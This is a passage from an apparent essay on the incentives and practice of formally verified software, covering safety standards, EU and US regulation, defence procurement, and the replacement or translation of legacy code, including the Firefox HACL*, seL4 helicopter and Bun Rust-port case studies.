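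The European railway software standard EN 50128, replaced by EN 50716 in 2023, listed formal proof as "highly recommended" for the two most demanding safety levels. A supplier that left out a highly recommended technique had to justify what it did instead. It also helped that the Paris transport operator had its own specialists who could judge a supplier's proofs, so it avoided the problem Akerlof described, in which used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Trains also have an unusually simple fallback, since most dangerous situations end when the train stops.

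Carmakers have less reason to use proofs. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, rates how strongly it recommends each technique at each of four risk levels. In the 2018 edition, formal verification of a software unit is only "recommended" for the two highest levels, while tests based on requirements are "highly recommended" for all four. A carmaker that proves a component correct therefore still has to test it, so the proof saves little testing. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach to AI in cars and calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI is safe enough.

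Engineers call such an argument an assurance case. Standards require one for cars, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*). For the infusion system, the main claim might be that the pump never delivers an overdose. The evidence would include the proof about the dose check, bench tests of the pump, and records showing that staff enter the right limits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended assurance cases for infusion pumps since 2014.

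An assurance case can include proofs, but there is no agreed way to decide how much a proof should count. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on real assurance cases. They most often judged a case through review by colleagues, a deliberate search for objections, and checklists. They distrusted methods that calculate a number for confidence. That distrust has some justification, because when two other researchers tried to reproduce the worked examples of such methods, they mostly failed or got implausible results. A manufacturer therefore can't be sure that a reviewer will give a proof more weight than a large number of test reports.

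### When an approved product changes

Certification can encourage a company to put verified parts into a new product but discourage it from adding them to an existing one. Approval usually covers a particular version of a product, and a manufacturer that changes it may have to repeat part of the process. As a hypothetical example, suppose a verified dose check would save a pump maker $300,000 over its lifetime and the proof costs $100,000. In a new pump, which needs approval anyway, the proof is worth its cost. If the pump is already on sale and approval of the change costs another $250,000, the total of $350,000 exceeds the saving, so the maker keeps the old dose check. The same reasoning applies in every sector where changes need approval.

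The need for new evidence when approved software changes also discourages other improvements. An engineer who finds a minor bug may leave it unfixed and tell users how to avoid it.

In the United States, a maker of medical devices generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is awkward for learned models, which developers want to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to get approval for certain changes in advance, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their effects. A later change that follows the plan needs no new submission.

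The plan for the infusion system might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on new patient records, as long as the model's errors on a fixed set of test cases stay below a stated size. A verified dose check would make such a plan easier to defend, because its proof would still hold after retraining. But a plan for retraining would not cover replacing the dose check itself.

### European law

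Three European laws raise the cost of faulty software for its maker, and none of them requires a proof.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
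| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, accuracy, robustness and security | Listed uses from 2 December 2027, AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a network. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, must normally supply security updates for at least five years, and must keep a software bill of materials. They must also send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

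In the invented example, such duties increase the $20,000 that the company saves by avoiding bugs. If five years of urgent repairs and reports would cost it more than $100,000, it should buy the proof even without extra sales. The Act also partly addresses the free-rider problem. Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds their library into a product must check it with due care. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the library, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes, but it doesn't have to pay for a proof beforehand. The Act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, so it wouldn't apply to the infusion pump.

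The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for certain harms even if it was not careless. These harms include death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a company's lost working time. For the library with 1,000 business users, s would therefore remain zero. For the infusion pump, s could be close to 1 if a defect injured patients.

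A proof would not settle such a case. A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a written specification may require less. If the dose check stops the pump and a patient on a ventilator wakes up, the code has met its specification, but a court could still find the pump defective. The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence will probably become harder to prove as AI agents make it cheaper to find hidden bugs.

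The Directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume that the product was defective if it refuses. But those records can also lose a manufacturer the case, so the rule may tempt some companies to record as little as the law allows.

The AI Act limits that temptation for high-risk systems, which must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logging rules don't require hash chains or any other specific protection against later changes, so a company could comply with a log much weaker than an auditor would want. The Act also requires an appropriate level of robustness and mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which a runtime check with a fallback could help provide. As evidence, a provider could offer either a proof about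 the check or test results.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies have had less reason to spend money on compliance early. Like the FDA, the Act makes some allowance for learning systems. A provider doesn't need a new assessment for a change that it described in advance and that the first assessment covered.

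The United States has no general equivalent of these laws, and software licences there usually exclude most liability. Illinois has an audit law for large AI developers, and audits create demand for records that outsiders can check, even where nobody asks for a formal proof.

### American defence software

DARPA asked the National Academies how the Department of Defense could get software that is both trustworthy and easy to change. The Academies' committee saw no use of formal methods in the department's systems, though it allowed that there might be some in classified projects. Yet defence ministries would seem to be natural buyers of proofs, since enemies will actively look for flaws in their systems.

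The committee blamed incentives. Commercial software companies can lose customers within days of a security failure, but the committee's members from the defence industry, and experts who briefed it, indicated that vulnerabilities would have no perceptible effect on a defence contractor's market position. The National Academies acknowledge that there is little hard data on this.

Contracts reward a contractor for delivering on time and meeting the specification, and treat fixing vulnerabilities as an extra cost. A contractor may therefore earn money by fixing its own bugs. If the company in the invented example were paid $20,000 for repairs instead of spending that amount on them, a proof would cost it $120,000 in all. The government official in charge has usually moved to another post by the time the system is delivered, and the system may then run for years before an enemy attacks it.

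The committee's recommendations would change several of these conditions:

- The department should strongly reward the use of formal methods in its most critical components, and encourage memory-safe languages for other code.
- DARPA should pay for specialists to join a few programmes, identify suitable components and build verified versions themselves.
- Software contracts should include support for the system's expected lifetime, with agreed terms for repairing vulnerabilities.
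- DARPA should develop and test a process for creating assurance cases and keeping them up to date.
- Programme managers should learn how to evaluate evidence from proofs and other methods.

A military system can't go into full operation without an authorisation to operate, which the department must renew periodically and after any major modification. Under a newer scheme, the department approves a development team's process, and the team can then release small changes without separate approval for each. The National Academies recommend that this scheme rely mainly on automatically generated evidence that is updated with every delivery. Machine-checked proofs are evidence of this kind.

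DARPA has funded formal methods research for years, and a study it commissioned unsurprisingly gives the agency a large role in spreading these methods. The study also predates the rapid fall in the cost of proofs in 2026. The National Academies gave no advice on how to use AI because it was changing too quickly for specific advice to last.

If DARPA paid to send in specialists, the contractor would get the verified component without paying the $100,000. But the contractor's engineers would have to keep the proofs valid after the specialists left. Unless the support contract paid for that work, they would have a strong incentive to drop the proofs the first time a change broke one.

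## Changing existing software

A verified component usually has to replace a component that an organisation already uses. Other programs rely on the old component, and people have grown used to its faults, so a replacement can meet its specification and still break the system. Suppose the hospital wants to replace the program that supplies the dose limits lo and hi for each drug and patient. Programmers who have since retired wrote it in COBOL, a business language that banks and governments still use.

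### Choosing a boundary

The engineer has to decide where the replaced part ends and list everything that crosses this boundary. The limits program receives a drug code and a patient number and returns two numbers, but the billing program may also read the limits program's data file directly every night. If it does, and the new program stores its data in a different form, billing stops. The engineer can't find this dependency in the limits program's source code, because the code that opens the file is in the billing program. The operating system can record which programs open the file, but a month of records could miss a program that runs once a year.

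Some code is hard to divide into parts that can be changed separately. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe a tool from Intel that translates C into Rust, one function or data structure at a time. When they tried it on a command-line program built on libgit2, a version-control library, they found that 133 functions and data structures referred to each other in a circle, so the tool had to translate all of them together.

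### Recovering what the old program does

To prove anything about a COBOL program, engineers need a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each statement in the language does. COBOL has no complete formal semantics, partly because every vendor added its own extensions. *A Strange Attractor* quotes the developers of a free COBOL compiler, who write that "a complete, pure COBOL-85 compiler won't compile most existing COBOL code" (COBOL-85 is the 1985 standard). Most installations also depend on preprocessors and other tools that the standard doesn't define. Each vendor's version needs its own semantics, which would help fewer people, so there is less reason to write it. Researchers who tried to define COBOL's semantics in the 1990s said their definition applied to 40% of the language.

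Even a single vendor's compiler can give the same source code different meanings, depending on its settings. Suppose a program declares a limit as a four-digit decimal number but stores it in binary in two bytes, which can hold values up to 65,535. The TRUNC setting in IBM's compiler determines what happens when the program sets that limit to 12,000. One choice keeps only the last four digits, making the limit 2,000, while another keeps the full 12,000. A team that has the source code but has lost the compiler settings can't tell which limit the program uses without running it.

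Running the old program shows what it does, but not whether anyone wanted it to do that. Cutting a limit of 12,000 to 2,000 is almost certainly a bug, but another program may compensate by adding 10,000 to every limit for that drug. If the new limits program correctly returns 12,000, the other program will turn it into 22,000. A language model can read and describe old code much faster than a person can, but the code doesn't record what the pharmacy intended, so a pharmacist has to decide.

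Engineers could avoid the dialects by verifying the compiled program instead, as DeepMind did for Signal, if someone first defined the mainframe's instructions formally.

### Building the new version and comparing it

The team can write the new program from the recovered specification or translate the old code. In a translation, the same expression can mean different things in the two languages. *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the project's own translator, which turns verified F\* programs into C. In the F\* program's 8-bit arithmetic, 255 + 1 wraps round to 0, so (255 + 1)/2 is 0. C converts both numbers to a larger type before adding them, so the result is 128. This mismatch was one of six translator bugs that the pen-and-paper proof, the translator's internal checks and the C compiler all missed. The researchers found the bugs by investigating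 failed tests.

Ideally, the team would prove that the old and new programs return the same result for every input. That requires a formal semantics for both languages, so for COBOL the team will usually have to run both programs on the same requests and look for differences. Let p be the share of real requests on which they differ. The chance that n randomly chosen requests reveal no difference is

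(1 − p)ⁿ

which is below 5% if p is greater than about 3/n. After 30,000 requests without a difference, the hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the programs disagree on fewer than 1 request in 10,000. This assumes that future requests resemble the sample. Requests collected in March can't reveal a mistake about 29 February.

Before Amazon put its verified authorisation engine into service, its engineers compared the engine with its predecessor on 10¹⁵ real requests, about ten days of traffic. Very few organisations have that much data, and the hospital would need centuries to collect it.

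### Running both and switching over

Engineers next install the new program beside the old one. Both receive every request, but only the old program's answers are used, and engineers investigate each disagreement. This is straightforward for a program that only returns numbers. If the program also orders drugs from a supplier, running both would place every order twice, so engineers redirect the new program's orders to a dummy supplier. The new program's connection to the real supplier then remains untested until the switch.

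The hospital can reduce the risk by switching one ward at a time and keeping the old program ready. But if the new program has saved a week of limits in a format the old one can't read, the hospital will lose those limits when it switches back. It can avoid this by saving everything in both formats until it no longer needs the old program.

Rolling back an update can make a failure worse, as it did at the American trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Its engineers had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. New orders carried a marker that activated long-unused code on the eighth server, which began buying and selling shares without stopping. The engineers then removed the new software from the other seven, which made the old code run there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No proof about the new software would have prevented this,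 because the failure came from the combination of old code, new orders and an incomplete installation.

### Verified cryptography in Firefox

Project Everest began at Microsoft Research in 2016, with partners at the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers wanted to write verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. They planned to deliver components separately so that users would not have to replace everything at once, as they would with a verified operating system.

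HACL\*, the project's cryptographic library, entered Firefox this way. In 2017, Firefox 57 got a verified version of Curve25519, which two computers use to agree on a secret key. Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* lists the later steps. Firefox 60 added ChaCha20 and Poly1305, which encrypt data and detect tampering, and versions 69, 77 and 79 brought improved implementations.

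An implementation of Curve25519 is easy to replace because its interface is small. The function takes a 32-byte secret and a 32-byte public value and returns 32 bytes. Mozilla could put the new code behind the existing function in NSS, Firefox's security library, without changing the rest of the browser.

The verified code's speed also helped. On 64-bit machines, Mozilla measured 19,500 operations a second with the verified code and 15,100 with the old code. It described this as almost 20% faster, though its own figures give 29%. According to *Shipping (some) HACL*, a 2018 account by one of the people who did the work, NSS's developers had required beforehand that the new code be no slower than the old, be readable, run on every supported system or have a substitute there, and fit into NSS's automated build.

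Making the code readable took more work than making it fast. The first C files from the translator weren't readable enough, but Mozilla recognised that editing them by hand would probably make the proofs worthless. The Everest researchers improved the translator instead. The code still contained needless type conversions and temporary variables, and reviewers accepted it even though they would have rejected such code from a human programmer. The new code also caused problems on BSD and Solaris, two less common operating systems that the researchers had not tested much.

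NSS's build reruns the proofs after every change and compares the generated C with the copy in the library, so it detects any edits a programmer makes to the copy. Mozilla's build servers therefore need the whole set of proof tools, while ordinary contributors can continue to read C.

Microsoft went further with EverParse, Everest's generator of verified parsers. Ahman and colleagues describe adding it to the build system that every Windows developer uses. When a developer edits a description of a message format, the build regenerates the C code, formatted to Windows coding rules. For network virtualisation, about 5,000 lines of description produce 30,000 lines of C. Microsoft wanted ordinary C partly so that engineers could patch it by hand in an emergency, but in five years of use they have never needed to. This report comes from EverParse's own developers, but Microsoft has kept using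 the tool and extended it to other products, which suggests that it works well.

Amazon's engineers translated their verified authorisation engine into readable Java, partly so that colleagues would trust it and could debug it.

### Why few programs use miTLS

Everest's TLS library, miTLS, was much less successful. TLS is the protocol that protects web connections, and most programs that use it call a library such as OpenSSL. A Strange Attractor points out that miTLS has a fundamentally different interface from OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. A TLS library has a far larger interface than Curve25519 because it manages connections, certificates, settings and errors, and an application may use hundreds of its functions.

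The interface is only part of the explanation, because miTLS was also unfinished. The researchers verified the part that encrypts the data but never completed the proof of the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. Their handshake code also relied on an unverified memory allocator. When Mozilla started using HACL\*, it said that Everest's TLS library needed more time to be ready for Firefox.

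Microsoft used miTLS for a while in msquic, a library for the then-new network protocol QUIC that its engineers began writing around 2018. The project had no existing TLS code to replace, and miTLS became its default for the handshake. Schannel, the established TLS library in Windows, replaced miTLS once it supported the latest version of TLS. A verified library therefore has to compete with what other libraries will offer in a few years, and those libraries may have more developers.

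The work on miTLS helped find bugs in the draft TLS 1.3 standard. Researchers later combined the Everest team's paper proof with newer tools to verify Bert13, a TLS 1.3 implementation in Rust.

### Proving existing code in place

Instead of replacing its existing code, an organisation can prove that code correct. This leaves every interface unchanged, but code that wasn't written to be verified is hard to verify. Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, judges that verifying all of OpenSSL would take too much effort. Each component would need many years of work by doctoral students, and 90% of the time goes on proving memory safety for C and assembly code. Amazon's engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny because they found this more effective than proving their old Java engine correct.

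There may be no tool to verify the property a team cares about. Engineers at BAE Systems had trouble debugging parsers and wanted to check existing ones against a specification. Li and colleagues found several generators that produce correct parsers, but no tool that could check an existing one.

Runtime Verification, which sells proofs about Rust code, usually begins with one function or small module. Two engineers spend four to eight weeks on it. The company advises clients to verify the core of a program and test the rest. If its engineers have to rewrite a function before verifying it, as they did with fold_matrix, someone still has to show that the old and new versions behave the same.

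The machine-code proofs of 2026 avoid this rewriting, and AI agents can now do most of the proof work. Verifying existing software in place is therefore more realistic than Bhargavan's estimate suggests, at least for simple properties such as the absence of crashes.

### Isolating the old code

Engineers can also leave a program unverified but limit what it can damage. DARPA tested this on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that started in 2012.

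The engineers moved the helicopter's mission computer onto seL4 in stages. They first ran the existing Linux software inside a virtual machine on seL4, which changed little for the software but allowed them to start separating its parts. They then moved the camera software, which was easier to attack and not needed for flight, into its own virtual machine, and gradually turned critical functions into small programs that ran directly on seL4.

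In 2015 a team of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the helicopter. DARPA gave them full control of the Linux system that ran the camera, but they could not break out of its compartment or disturb the flight controls. The hackers were attacking the boundary that seL4's isolation theorems describe, so their failure supports the theorems' assumptions about hardware and configuration, which the proofs can't establish, though it doesn't show that an attack is impossible.

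The result also shows why isolation suits legacy software. Nobody had to find out exactly what the camera software did or fix its bugs. Isolation would help much less with the hospital's limits program. It could stop the program from interfering with the pump driver, but not from returning 2,000 when the limit should be 12,000.

### Hardware that checks every pointer

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, protects old C and C++ code with very few changes to the code. C programs find data through pointers, which are normally just memory addresses. On a CHERI processor, each pointer also contains the bounds of the memory it may reach and the operations it permits, and a hidden tag marks the pointer as genuine. If a program overwrites part of a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the program can no longer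 use that pointer to access memory.

The bounds would stop the model-file overflow described earlier. When the program tries to write the first number past the reserved space, the address is outside the pointer's bounds, so the processor stops the program. The bug is still there, but an attacker can't use it to overwrite other memory.

In 2021 the Cambridge researchers and their partners reported adapting a desktop system with about six million lines of C and C++ by changing about 1,600 lines, or 0.026%. Researchers have also used Isabelle to prove that code running on Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, can't create a pointer with more access than the pointers already available to it. The proof covers Arm's definition of the instructions, so the circuits could still contain mistakes.

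CHERI needs new processors, so the hospital can't add it to pumps it already owns. It also turns a possible attack into a crash, which is usually an improvement, but a pump needs a safe fallback for when its software stops. A program that uses memory after releasing it needs more protection, because the old pointer may still have valid bounds.

### Translating C to Rust

Translating software into safe Rust removes most memory errors, because the compiler rejects them. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes TRACTOR, a programme that aims to automate the translation from C and match the quality of a skilled Rust developer's work. In a keynote about the programme, Wallach (2026) said that rewriting old C software entirely by hand is too expensive. According to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, older translation programs produce long-winded Rust that is still unsafe.

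Intel's tool uses a language model to translate each piece of C into Rust, but conventional software chooses the piece, gathers the surrounding code and determines what to keep. A line at the top of every file makes the compiler reject unsafe code. The tool also generates wrappers that let the remaining C program call the new Rust functions. The original tests can run on the partly translated program after each step, so an error shows up close to the step that caused it.

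In August 2026, Arvinte and Cornelius reported results on 80 C projects selected by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, each 150 to 3,000 lines long. A translation counted as successful only if it passed every test for its project.

| Model | Successful without test results | Successful when the tool used test results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

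Newer models would probably do better. But some projects have only one test, so "successful" can mean very little.

The libgit2 program was far larger, at about 112,000 lines. Arvinte and Cornelius translated it without using its tests, to find out how much repair it would need. Claude Opus 4.6 translated about 4,600 functions and data structures at an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but it did not work properly. The help command ran, but "git blame", which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the program compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. The model had also left several file operations as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted.

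A developer with an AI assistant needed eight hours and $6.50 in model fees to repair the program. Afterwards it completed the official benchmark script, and "git blame" gave exactly the right output on Git's own source code. The repair was cheap, but this output confirms that the program is correct for only one command on one codebase.

If a project lacks good tests, a model can write those too. Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 of the smaller libraries, covering 88% of branches on average, for about $13 per library. The translator did as well with these tests as with tests from experts. Firmware is harder to translate because code that controls hardware directly can't be entirely safe Rust.

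### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers originally wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In May 2026 one engineer used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at normal prices, or 31 cents a line, and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

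Sumner's evidence that the two versions behave alike comes mainly from Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, so the team could run them on either version. On one Linux system, the tests made 1,386,826 comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner merged the Rust version only after every test had passed on all platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Two further instances of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for faults and without seeing the first instance's reasoning. They found serious bugs, but copies of one model may overlook the same things.

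The tests and reviews missed 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. One came from an expression that looks almost identical in the two languages. Zig always runs a call inside "assert", but Rust leaves out a call inside "debug_assert!" from the version that users receive. The translated call added a file to a list, so developers' test builds worked while released builds did not. Another error lowered the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but only a test that also exceeded it would reveal the error.

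Later use provides further evidence. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting the program Anthropic distributes. Prisma, a database company, chose the Rust version because it handled memory leaks and connection failures that had caused trouble before. Bun (2026) reports that the rewrite reached ordinary users on 20 August in version 1.4.

Nobody has proved the Rust and Zig versions of Bun equivalent, and strict equivalence would have been the wrong goal because the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last release written in Zig. It would be more useful to prove that the Rust version gives the same results whenever the Zig version runs without a memory error, much as CompCert's theorem excludes C programs with undefined behaviour. This proof would require formal definitions of both languages and of the C and C++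 libraries that Bun calls. About 4% of the Rust code is still marked as unsafe, so the compiler's guarantee of memory safety doesn't cover the whole program.

Translating software into another programming language is now so fast that most of the effort should go into comparing the new version with the old one. Bun had over a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language, but the hospital's limits program probably has none.

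### Models that learned from the old component's errors

Replacing a component can make a learned model worse even if the new component is correct. Suppose the old patient-data interface converts pounds to kilograms by dividing by 2 instead of about 2.2, so a patient who weighs 154 pounds (70 kg) is recorded as 77 kg. Doctors, who see the real patient, set an infusion rate of 7 ml/h. A model trained on many such records learns to divide the recorded weight by 11, which gives the right rate from the wrong weight. If the interface is then corrected, the same model divides 70 by 11 and sets the rate at about 6.4 ml/h, which is too low.

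The hospital then installs a verified interface, which correctly reports 70 kg. The model proposes 70/11, or about 6.4 ml/h, and the patient gets 9% too little sedative. The new interface passes every test, and the dose check accepts the rate because it only prevents overdoses.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, had a real error of this kind in its function for resizing images. To shrink a row of four pixels a, b, c, d to two, the old function sampled the row at the wrong points and returned

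a, c

With the sampling points in the right places, the same method returns

(a + b)/2, (c + d)/2

The developers corrected the misalignment in version 2, released in 2019, but kept the old function available for older programs. A model trained on the misaligned images can therefore continue to receive them. In 2023 Yan Wang and colleagues tested more than 20 models with resizing and similar steps that differed between training and use. They found that the differences could affect results in several kinds of task, including image classification and object detection.

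Retraining doesn't always solve the problem. Ruihan Wu and colleagues showed in 2021 that improving one model can make a later model worse, even after the later model has been retrained on the improved output. They found this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. Their components were learned models, so this effect may be less common with conventional code.

The hospital therefore has to test the model and the new interface together, on patients for whom it knows suitable rates. If the results are worse, it can multiply the weight by 1.1 before passing it to the model, and give every other program the correct value. This restores the old behaviour immediately, but it keeps the mistake in the code, where a later engineer may correct it without knowing that the model depends on it. If the hospital kept the original weights in pounds, the better long-term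 solution is to convert them again, retrain the model and validate it as a new one.
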